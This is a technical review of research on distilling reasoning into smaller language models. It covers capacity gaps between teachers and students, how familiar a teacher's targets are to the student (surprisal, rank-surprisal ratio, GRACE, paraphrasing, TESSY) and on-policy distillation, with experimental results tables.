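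Li and colleagues also used Lin and colleagues' token-shift method to see what a 3-billion-parameter student had learned. The tokens whose rank among the student's options changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This is consistent with shallow imitation but doesn't prove it. In one example, a student trained on long traces kept repeating the same reasoning and never stopped, which is better evidence of a problem.

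Li and colleagues' remedy, Mix Distillation, combines one part harder material with four parts easier material. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 after training on a mixture of long and short traces, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short ones. It scored 45.8 after training on a mixture of traces from large and small teachers, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 for the separate sets. They explain the gains by suggesting that the mixture as a whole may be closer to what the student would write, which makes the harder examples easier to learn.

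### Whether distillation helped at all

Li and colleagues compared their students only with one another. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the original code and data and also tested each student before training. In most configurations, the student performed better before distillation than after it.

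A score 7.1 points lower after long traces may therefore mean that long traces did more damage, not that the student learned less from them. Distance could still be the reason, since unfamiliar targets might disturb a well-tuned small model more than familiar ones. But if the student gained nothing from either teacher, these experiments can't measure how much a student gains from a strong one. Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause of the damage open. The students may have forgotten earlier training, or the teachers' solutions may have been worse than the data Qwen's developers had used for instruction tuning.

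Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for at least part of Mix Distillation's success. Li and colleagues' code updated the student's weights after every 2 examples in ordinary distillation but after every 20 in the mixed version, so two passes over 4,539 examples meant 4,539 updates in the first and about 454 in the second. If training harms the student, a method with a tenth as many updates will look better whatever data it uses.

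To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the large teacher's solutions alone, with 20 examples per update. It matched or beat the student trained on the mixture, which is strong evidence that mixing large and small teachers added little in that setting. They did not repeat the test for mixtures of long and short traces, or for the 3-billion-parameter students in which Li and colleagues had reported the gains. Those results could still reflect a real benefit.

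### Results on tasks where the student has more to learn

They also object to the rule that both teachers must have solved a problem. The rule is a sensible control for comparing two explanations of the same problem, but a developer would use every correct solution available. A stronger teacher usually supplies more of them, including solutions to harder problems, and the rule removes both advantages.

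Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore designed a second set of experiments around a developer's choice. They used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 points on average when every prompt included a few worked examples. Fifteen tasks qualified, including sorting words and tracking objects that people swap, but none of the maths tests did. The students were Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each learned from all of its teacher's correct solutions. The large and small teachers now had 72 billion and 14 billion parameters, so every student was smaller than its teacher.

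The researchers would count it as evidence of a capacity gap if the smaller, less capable teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes and its advantage shrank or reversed as students grew. On a task about people's daily schedules, for example, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 78% after learning from the smaller teacher and 62% after learning from the larger one. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 100% and 99%, respectively.

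| Comparison | Tasks where distillation consistently helped | Of these, tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small teachers | 11 of 15 | 8 |
| Long and short traces | 10 of 15 | 2 |

These counts show the opposite pattern to Li and colleagues' results, in which trace length had the clearer effect on small students. One reason may be that the long traces for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks were less extreme. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter student wrote about 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long traces and 576 after short ones. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the corresponding student wrote 448 and 244. Finding gaps on only two of ten tasks is therefore weak evidence that very long mathematical traces are safe for small students.

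The counts are also uncertain. Each task had only about 100 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and most results come from a single training run. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable capacity gap. But they chose tasks where the original runs had shown no gap or no consistent benefit from distillation, so we still don't know whether the eight gaps would appear again in repeated runs. With Gemma teachers, only one of five tasks showed a gap.

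They advise developers to check that the distilled student beats the untrained one and then, if the candidate teachers differ greatly, to choose the stronger teacher. The check matters most when the student is already competent. On a counting task that fell just short of the 30-point threshold, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 82% before distillation and between 40% and 56% after learning from any of the four teachers. The advice to choose the stronger teacher is based mainly on two tasks, bracket completion and word sorting. In the bracket task, the large teacher was about twice as accurate as the small one. Over three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.7% with the large teacher and 13.0% with the small one.

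### Stronger teachers during pretraining

In the reasoning experiments, each teacher writes its own solutions, so changing the teacher also changes the training text. Distillation during pretraining avoids this because the student learns to match each teacher's next-token probabilities on the same ordinary web pages. Differences in text length or wording therefore can't explain why one teacher produces a better student than another.

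Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters in this way and still found a capacity gap. As the teacher improved, the KL divergence between teacher and student always grew. Beyond some point, the student's predictions of real text became worse. They describe the student's loss on that text as a sum:

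student's loss = teacher's loss + cost of imperfect imitation

A better teacher has a lower loss, but imperfect imitation then adds more to the student's loss. In an invented example, replacing a teacher whose loss is 2.5 nats per token with one whose loss is 2.3 raises the loss added by imperfect imitation from 0.2 to 0.3, so the student's loss falls from 2.7 to 2.6. If the next teacher has a loss of 2.2 but imperfect imitation adds 0.45, the student's loss rises to 2.65. In the full law, the added loss shrinks as the student gets more parameters or training tokens, so a student with more of either can benefit from a better teacher.

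The harm from a stronger teacher also depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the gap between teacher and student as one of learning capacity, which includes the student's ability to find a good solution as well as to represent one. This fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that a student can fail to match a teacher of its own size.

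In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed a simpler rule, that the best teacher is about two and a half times the size of the student. They treat such a linear rule as a special case that applies when developers train each teacher on the amount of data that makes best use of their computing budget. A small teacher trained for longer can be as good as a larger one, or equally too strong for the student.

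In their account, ordinary pretraining does at least as well as distillation when there is enough data. Distillation saves computing power only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and the teacher either already exists or has other uses.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, using four model sizes and six amounts of training data, and distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. Each student learned from a weighted combination of the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token. When the teacher's probabilities had a high weight, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement well on held-out text from the training corpus, as Busbridge and colleagues would expect. On other kinds of text, teachers with the same loss but different sizes produced students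 that performed differently, and the smaller teachers' students often did better, so a teacher's loss on one corpus doesn't fully measure what a student can learn from it.

The strongest teacher improved accuracy on 15 standard tests less than some weaker ones did. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one of the student's own size improved accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary pretraining, while the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved it by 2.8%. The 8-billion-parameter teacher also gave a 4.3% gain when trained on only 30 billion tokens, which is similar to Cho and Hariharan's success with teachers whose training they stopped early. But the student's accuracy without a teacher was about 40%, so these gains differ by only about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also describe these accuracy results as noisy, and they selected the best weight for each type of test separately.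 Their evidence that the benefit levels off as teachers improve is stronger than their evidence that it reverses.

How much the student relies on its teacher may matter as much as which teacher it has. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved a larger student's accuracy by 1.3% when the teacher's probabilities had a weight of one-fifth. When the student learned from that teacher alone, its accuracy fell by 4.5%. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's solutions resembles learning from the teacher alone, since the training data includes no independent text to offset the teacher's errors.

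### What else changes when the teacher changes

In most of the reasoning results, switching to a stronger teacher changes at least five things at once. The stronger teacher's solutions may be more accurate, longer and different in style. If developers keep only correct answers, the stronger teacher also supplies more examples, and some of the extra ones come from harder problems. Any of these changes could make the student better or worse.

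The bracket task shows how much the supply of examples can matter. Of 150 training problems, the small teacher solved 49 and the large one 90. In the original runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 14% with the small teacher and 49% with the large one. When Kajitsuka and colleagues restricted both to the same 44 problems, it scored 12% with either. Across all 15 tasks and four student sizes, the same restriction reversed the order of the large and small teachers:

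| Teacher | Students' average, all correct solutions | Students' average, only problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small (14B) | 67.49% | 65.70% |
| Large (72B) | 67.95% | 64.34% |
| Short traces | 68.09% | 64.92% |
| Long traces | 69.09% | 66.11% |

Even these results partly support Li and colleagues' basic claim, because the large teacher's solutions were slightly less useful when both teachers covered the same problems. When all its solutions were used, the extra ones made up for this. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the number of examples, but limiting training to shared problems also removed those that only the large teacher could solve. Training on a random 44 of the large teacher's 90 bracket solutions would help separate the effect of quantity from that of difficulty.

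The limit on answer length during testing can also change whether short or long training traces give better results. When Kajitsuka and colleagues cut off answers at 512 tokens, the students with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters did better after training on short traces. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the students with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters did slightly better after training on long ones. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better after long traces at every limit, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found in mathematics.

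The amount of data may matter even more than these comparisons suggest, since all of the reasoning experiments were small. After training on a few thousand long traces, Li and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter student solved none of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 28.9%. DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the amount of data is not the only possible explanation. Still, its score shows that some small students can learn from a distant teacher's long solutions.

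None of these experiments isolates distance, because the teachers differ in what they teach as well as in how familiar their text is to the student. Yang and colleagues' comparison of 55 teacher–student pairs comes closer, since it also measures surprisal. The cleanest test is to keep the teacher and the content of its solutions the same and change only the wording. Strong teachers can also fail in a different way when they score text the student wrote.

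## Experiments that measure or change how unfamiliar the targets are

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of distance by measuring it or changing it. In some studies, they calculate how familiar each teacher's text is to a student before training, then check whether this predicts the student's later scores. In others, they edit the targets, for example by having a model reword them, and see whether the student learns more.

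### Familiarity as a predictor

Yang and colleagues repeated each of their 55 teacher–student pairings with three sets of solutions and averaged the students' scores over four maths tests. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 91.1. The smallest student, Qwen-2.5-3B, scored only 29.6 after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but 33.3 after training on solutions from a Qwen-3 model with 4 billion parameters. The largest student, Qwen-3-14B, scored about the same with either teacher (77.1 and 76.8).

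For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, seven of the teachers compare as follows:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Tokens per solution | Average surprisal (nats) | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 10,993 | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 8,798 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,474 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,070 | 0.82 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 12,078 | 0.83 | 47.3 |
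| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 3,643 | 1.13 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 3,823 | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The most familiar and the least familiar solutions both produced weaker students than Qwen-3-8B's solutions did. Yang and colleagues conclude that good solutions balance familiarity with new information, but surprisal alone captures this balance poorly. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same surprisal, yet their students' scores differ by 4.7 points. Other differences between the teachers may also have affected the results. Magistral-Small is the weakest of the 11 teachers, which could explain its student's low score. The two teachers in the table with the least familiar solutions wrote solutions less than half as long as the others', so their students trained on much less text.

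### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues propose a measure that also uses each token's rank. The rank is 1 for the token the student considers most probable at that point, 2 for the next most probable, and so on. For a whole solution, the rank-surprisal ratio is

(sum of the tokens' ranks, each capped at 100) / (sum of the tokens' surprisals)

and a lower value should mean a more useful target. These three invented four-token sequences show how it works:

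| Sequence | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 1.47 | 3.4 |
| Unlikely but highly ranked | 0.60, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 8 | 5.81 | 1.4 |
| Alien | 0.60, 0.03, 0.002, 0.0001 | 1, 6, 40, 250 | 147 (with the cap) | 19.44 | 7.6 |

The student would write most of the familiar sequence anyway, so training on it changes little. In the middle sequence, most tokens are improbable but still rank second or third among the student's predictions, so training can move them to first. The alien sequence contains tokens that the student ranks below dozens of alternatives. Its high surprisal causes large updates, but the student has little existing behaviour to build on.

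Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated student that usually writes in one pattern and occasionally in another. Text in the less common pattern had the lowest ratio. The simulation can't show that such text teaches best, because Yang and colleagues assumed this in designing it.

With real solutions, the ratio distinguishes QwQ-32B (2.78) from DeepSeek-R1 (3.00), because QwQ-32B's tokens rank slightly higher on average. The ratio is less accurate for the least familiar teachers: Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has a better (lower) ratio than GPT-OSS-20B (3.47 against 3.83), but its student scored 7.5 points lower.

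Yang and colleagues tested the ratio across all the teachers using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The strength of the correlation with the students' scores, averaged over the five students, was 0.86 for the ratio, 0.59 for rank, 0.49 for surprisal and 0.23 for the teacher's own score. But each student's correlation is based on only 11 teachers, and the ratio's average falls to 0.70 if ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100. If the researchers chose the cap after seeing these results, 0.86 is probably too high.

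They also used the ratio to choose training data. Each problem had 33 solutions, three from each teacher, and they kept the one with the lowest ratio for the student. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.2 after training on these solutions, compared with 45.7 for randomly chosen solutions and 46.4 for those with the lowest surprisal. More than half of the chosen solutions came from QwQ-32B, so much of the benefit may come from identifying a good teacher. When the researchers removed QwQ-32B and three other teachers, the student scored 50.0. It had scored 52.0 after training only on solutions from Qwen-3-8B, one of the remaining teachers. The ratio therefore looks more useful for finding a suitable teacher than for picking the best solution to each problem.

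Some student models did better with a large unselected dataset than with a small selected one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.5 after training on 5,000 selected solutions and 41.5 after training on 55,000 unselected ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that it needed more data because its earlier training included less reasoning. Qwen-3-14B did better with the selected solutions, scoring 78.6 compared with 72.7.

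### Predicting results from the student's gradients

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, look at how training on a teacher's answers would change the student's parameters. For any example, the gradient gives the direction and size of the change that the example calls for. Their score, GRACE, uses the student's gradients on about 2,000 of the teacher's answers, each compressed to 512 numbers. It splits the answers into ten groups and averages this quantity over all of them:

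hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

Here h is the gradient for one answer, and Σ describes how often the gradients in the other nine groups point in each direction. Suppose there are only two directions, and 90% of the other groups' gradients point in the first and 10% in the second. A gradient of length 1 adds 1/0.9, or about 1.1, to the score if it points in the common direction, and 1/0.1, or 10, if it points in the rare one. A low score therefore means that training on the answers would change the model only slightly, or in ways that many other answers would also change it. Training is then less likely to depend on the peculiarities of a few examples.

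Panigrahi and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on school maths problems, using answers from 15 teachers at several levels of randomness. The student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with GRACE, 0.44 with the student's initial loss on the answers, and 0.11 with the teacher's accuracy. The teacher selected using GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best, while the most accurate teacher, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, produced one 7.7 points below the best. The student also learned more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher, so being from the same family did not guarantee a good match.

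They also used the student as its own teacher. This made the teacher's distribution as close as possible to the student's, but the resulting student was right only 4% of the time.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GRACE had an average correlation of only 0.59. Yang's group used long reasoning traces and larger students, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues used short solutions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But each group found that its own measure performed best, so a comparison by other researchers would be more convincing. GRACE can also fail if a teacher's outputs are repetitive. Repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients, which improves the score even though the student learns nothing useful.

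### Wrong solutions from a model and correct ones from people

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared solutions written by people with solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the model, then built one training set from those with correct final answers and another from those with wrong ones. The table gives each student's best accuracy during training, with the average over all recorded results in brackets.

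| Training solutions | Gemma-2-2B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 17% (14%) | 19% (17%) | 29% (22%) | 39% (25%) |
| Model, correct answer | 23% (19%) | 22% (18%) | 38% (30%) | 58% (48%) |
| Model, wrong answer | 19% (16%) | 23% (15%) | 40% (30%) | 59% (49%) |

The students started with a lower loss on the model's solutions than on the human ones, so Chandra and colleagues attribute the gains partly to familiarity. On GSM8K, training on solutions that all ended in wrong answers beat training on correct human ones by 11 to 20 points. The MATH results are much less certain, because the test has 500 problems and a difference of two points could easily be chance. Llama's best MATH score was higher after training on wrong answers than on human solutions, but its average was lower. Picking the best result from each run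 favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B already scored 17% and 19% on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. A third student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 53% and gained little from any of the datasets.

A wrong final answer may follow mostly sound reasoning. One problem was to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The answer is nine. In one solution, Gemma-2-27B-IT divided the problem into the right cases but miscounted two of them and got 15. In another, it counted the same case three times and happened to get nine. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten of the model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with correct answers, four had serious reasoning errors. These samples are small, but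 they help explain why filtering by final answer made little difference in Guha and colleagues' experiments. Adding such a filter to the rank-surprisal ratio did not improve Yang and colleagues' results either.

Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle where the student combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 makes 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. Three students scored 34% to 38% after training on the model's correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on its wrong ones. The same model wrote both sets, so a difference in style is unlikely to explain the gap. The wrong solutions still helped somewhat, since the students had scored 6% to 16% before training, with four examples in the prompt. These solutions followed the rules of the puzzle, and many of their individual calculations were right.

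Chandra and colleagues then asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to write thoroughly flawed solutions. In one, it worked out how many lemons a recipe needs by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these with its correct solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. The student's best accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. Its initial loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 on every mixture, compared with 0.86 on the human solutions. Completely flawed solutions were therefore more familiar to the student than the human ones, but it learned far less from them.

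### Rewording the same solutions

In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's rose from 30% to 37%. The 9-billion-parameter model scored higher with the paraphrases than with solutions Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote from scratch (34%). On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, paraphrasing raised the scores of three students by 5 to 18 points.

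The paraphrasing changed almost nothing except the wording, but the measured change in familiarity was tiny. On the MATH solutions, perplexity fell from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 nats per token. Either a very small change in average surprisal can matter a lot, or the paraphrases helped for another reason.

One of Chandra and colleagues' examples suggests two such reasons. The problem asks for the probability that a random point in a square lies inside a circle. The human solution gives the circle's area as π(1²), while the paraphrase first states the formula πr² and then substitutes the radius. The paraphrase also ends with the exact final-answer sentence the prompt asks for, which the human solution lacks. So despite the instruction not to add anything, the paraphrases may have made some steps clearer and taught the student the expected format.

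### Targets that the teacher and student write together

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to keep a strong teacher's reasoning and replace only its style. Their student was Qwen-3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, and their teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. Their method, TESSY, has the student write phrases such as "Okay, let's see" and the teacher write the parts that help solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time. When a small classifier detects a switch between style and substance, TESSY deletes everything after that point and the other model continues. The student also writes the final answer after the reasoning.

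They trained the student on 80,000 examples from programming contests and compared TESSY with several other sources of targets on new programming problems:

| Training targets | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Teacher's solutions | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student's solutions, written after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
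| Best of five student solutions, chosen by the teacher | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

Training on the teacher's solutions made the student much worse, while training with TESSY improved it, even though the teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens. Familiarity alone can't explain the improvement, because training on the best of the student's own solutions barely helped. Training on solutions the student wrote after seeing the teacher's answer made it worse. Seeing the answer may have let the student skip steps, so even targets it writes itself can depend on hidden information.

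TESSY helped more when the teacher differed more from the student. On OJBench, its advantage over the teacher's own solutions was about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with a larger Qwen-3 model. Students also scored 2 to 3 points lower when a different Qwen-3 model supplied the style instead of the student itself. These results are good evidence that a mismatch in style can be harmful.

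TESSY also shortened the solutions. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the teacher and student working together scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, because the teacher often needed more tokens than that. With a limit of 64,000, the teacher alone scored slightly higher. The student was tested with a limit of 40,000 tokens, so part of its gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. Training the student on teacher solutions that were shortened without changing their style would show how much.

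### Legal summaries by experts and models

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* compares summaries by experts with summaries by two teacher models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-5-mini. A language model judges what share of a court opinion's important arguments each summary covers. The two teachers scored almost the same (0.738 and 0.742), which makes this a useful test of whether quality explains the results.

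| Training summaries | Median perplexity across students | 0.6B student | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Experts | 34.1–76.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6–28.8 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.7–19.3 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

For the three larger students, more familiar summaries were always better targets. The smallest student learned more from the experts' summaries than from GPT-5-mini's, although the experts' were less familiar to it. Expert summaries helped the two smallest students and harmed the two largest, which started with more skill.

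A Llama student with 3 billion parameters also showed this pattern, so being in the same model family as the Qwen teacher does not fully explain it. The Llama student scored 0.69 before training, 0.75 after training on Qwen3-14B's summaries and 0.48 after training on the experts' summaries. Some students trained on expert summaries wrote a single sentence about legal costs, while others wrote fluent summaries that left out the court's decision.

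The expert summaries may also have contained facts missing from the student's input, because the experts summarised the complete opinions but the researchers cut those opinions to 4,096 tokens for training. Such facts would raise perplexity and could also teach the student to guess.

The smallest student learned which kinds of points a summary should include but got no better at stating them correctly. After training on Qwen3-14B's summaries, it left out 31% of the points instead of 56%, but the share it got wrong rose from 10% to 12%. With GPT-5-mini's summaries, that share rose to 14%. The 8-billion-parameter student improved on both measures with either teacher.

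### Why familiar targets might work better

One explanation is that familiar wording leaves the student less to learn besides the content. TESSY supports this most directly, because its advantage was largest with the teacher whose style differed most from the student's.

Clearer steps could also explain many of these results. Spelled-out steps are easier to predict, so low surprisal may be a sign of a clear solution rather than the reason it teaches well. Model-written solutions and paraphrases could both benefit from having clearer steps. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rewording some solutions without changing their steps and adding missing steps to others without changing their style, but none of these experiments did both.

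Familiar targets may also help by doing less damage. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on the same 1,000 solutions from an outside source. The strongest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fell from an average of 59.3 to 51.4 on five maths tests, while three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had lower initial scores, gained 2.7 to 5.6 points. Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on shortened versions of its own solutions. It scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3 after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 73.3 before any of this training. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two sources is two problems. The fall from 73.3 is larger and shows that training on a model's own text can also do harm, at least when the text has been shortened.

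Avoiding damage probably explains much of the benefit for students that are already good at the task, including the larger legal students. But it can't explain why TESSY raised Qwen-3-8B well above its original scores. It also explains Yang and colleagues' results less well, because their students were base models with no instruction tuning to lose.

### Whether the best distance is the same elsewhere

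Even in mathematics, the best surprisal depends on the student. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the three best teachers for Qwen-3-14B wrote solutions with an average surprisal of 0.59 to 0.66 nats for that student. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 0.87 to 0.95 nats. A developer who chose a cutoff of 0.7 nats to suit Qwen would therefore discard the best data for Llama.

The legal summaries differ even more. The lowest median perplexity for any student was 9.7, or about 2.3 nats, so the best legal targets were less familiar than GPT-OSS-20B's maths solutions, which were too unfamiliar to teach Qwen-2.5-7B well. The two studies may have calculated surprisal differently, but summaries also allow many more reasonable wordings than a line of algebra does. There was no sign that the most familiar summaries taught too little, but a study with only three sources could easily miss this.

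The more elaborate measures have had little testing outside mathematics. Students trained on maths solutions with a low rank-surprisal ratio also did better on graduate-level science questions, averaging 40.4% against 35.3% for those trained on a random selection. This suggests what they learned carried over to science, but Yang and colleagues have not used the ratio to choose science or programming data. Panigrahi and colleagues tried GRACE on ARC, a set of school science questions. It predicted results better than the other measures that don't require checking answers, but some teachers with very poor GRACE scores still produced strong students.

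## On-policy distillation: the teacher corrects the student's own outputs

TESSY made a teacher's solutions more familiar to the student by having the student write part of each one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole answer and the teacher only scores it. If unfamiliar text were the only obstacle to learning from a strong teacher, on-policy distillation would remove it.

### How the algorithm works

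Two 2023 papers, *MiniLLM* by Gu and colleagues and another by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced on-policy distillation for language models. *MiniLLM* trained the student to reduce the reverse KL on its own samples. Agarwal and colleagues built a more general framework that lets developers mix the student's text with outside text and choose among several measures of distance.

The version that Thinking Machines uses repeats four steps:

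1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the log-probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes each answer once, without writing anything. This gives the teacher's log-probability for every token, after the same prefix.
3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and uses the difference as that token's reward.
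4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

For token yₜ in an answer to prompt x, the reward is

log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the earlier three-token example, the student gave the tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and Teacher B gave them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The rewards are therefore −2.64, −1.61 and +2.89. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, they average −2.11, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed, so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL.

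This method scores every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole answer. The developer can also train on unfinished answers, because no reward depends on how the answer ends. Each token's reward doesn't include the token's effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines tried taking later rewards into account and saw no improvement.

One of its examples is a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the puzzle as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it was easy to predict from the reasoning before it.

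### Large gains at low cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from a model that had already gone through off-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
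| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computing time, although its lead on the science questions was only two points. It needed so little computing time partly because a stronger teacher already existed. A developer without one would have to train it first.

Thinking Machines reproduced the main result in October 2025. It first ran SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates.

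The company measured the compute for that run but estimated it for the alternatives. It extrapolated from its SFT runs that SFT alone would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation would then use about a ninth as much compute as SFT if the teacher's text already exists, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate it. Two million may be too high, since Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student reached 69.0% with 1.2 million examples. If 1.2 million were enough here too, the ninefold saving would shrink to about fivefold. The estimate for reinforcement learning comes from Qwen's GPU hours and assumptions about how efficiently SFT runs.

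The replication was also an easy case because the teacher was close to the student. Thinking Machines actually used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which Qwen's developers had made by further training the student's own base model. In another experiment, the company improved Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. The student matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Even training on a single maths problem, which the student answered 5,120 times, brought it close to the teacher's level. The student couldn't have learned much mathematics from one problem, so it could probably write such solutions already and mainly learned to prefer them.

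### Stronger teachers that add nothing

Li, Zuo and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for cases where on-policy distillation fails. Their student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They compared two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model improved by reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on R1's solutions, which was slightly better at maths than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B when trained with it, but did not improve at all when trained with the 7-billion-parameter model.

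Li and colleagues tracked the overlap ratio, the fraction of the top 16 tokens that the student and teacher share at each position in the student's answers. During training, the ratio rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful run and stalled in the failed one. But the shared tokens already held 97% to 99% of both models' probability, so the tokens that became shared later carried very little. The rising ratio may be a sign that the student is learning rather than the reason it learns.

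They propose two conditions for success. The first is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. To test this, they trained a base model with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers whose scores were broadly similar. The teacher that had gone straight from a base model to reinforcement learning had the higher initial overlap with the student and produced better results. The other teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's scores did not.

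The second condition is that the teacher can do something the student hasn't already learned from its own training. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, teachers with extra reinforcement learning passed on a larger share of their advantage than teachers from the student's own training pipeline.

A reverse experiment supports this. When Li and colleagues distilled JustRL-1.5B towards its earlier version, it returned to its old scores. Distilling it towards the 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered its scores to about the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The two teachers apparently gave almost the same probabilities on the student's text, so the larger one's extra ability had no visible effect.

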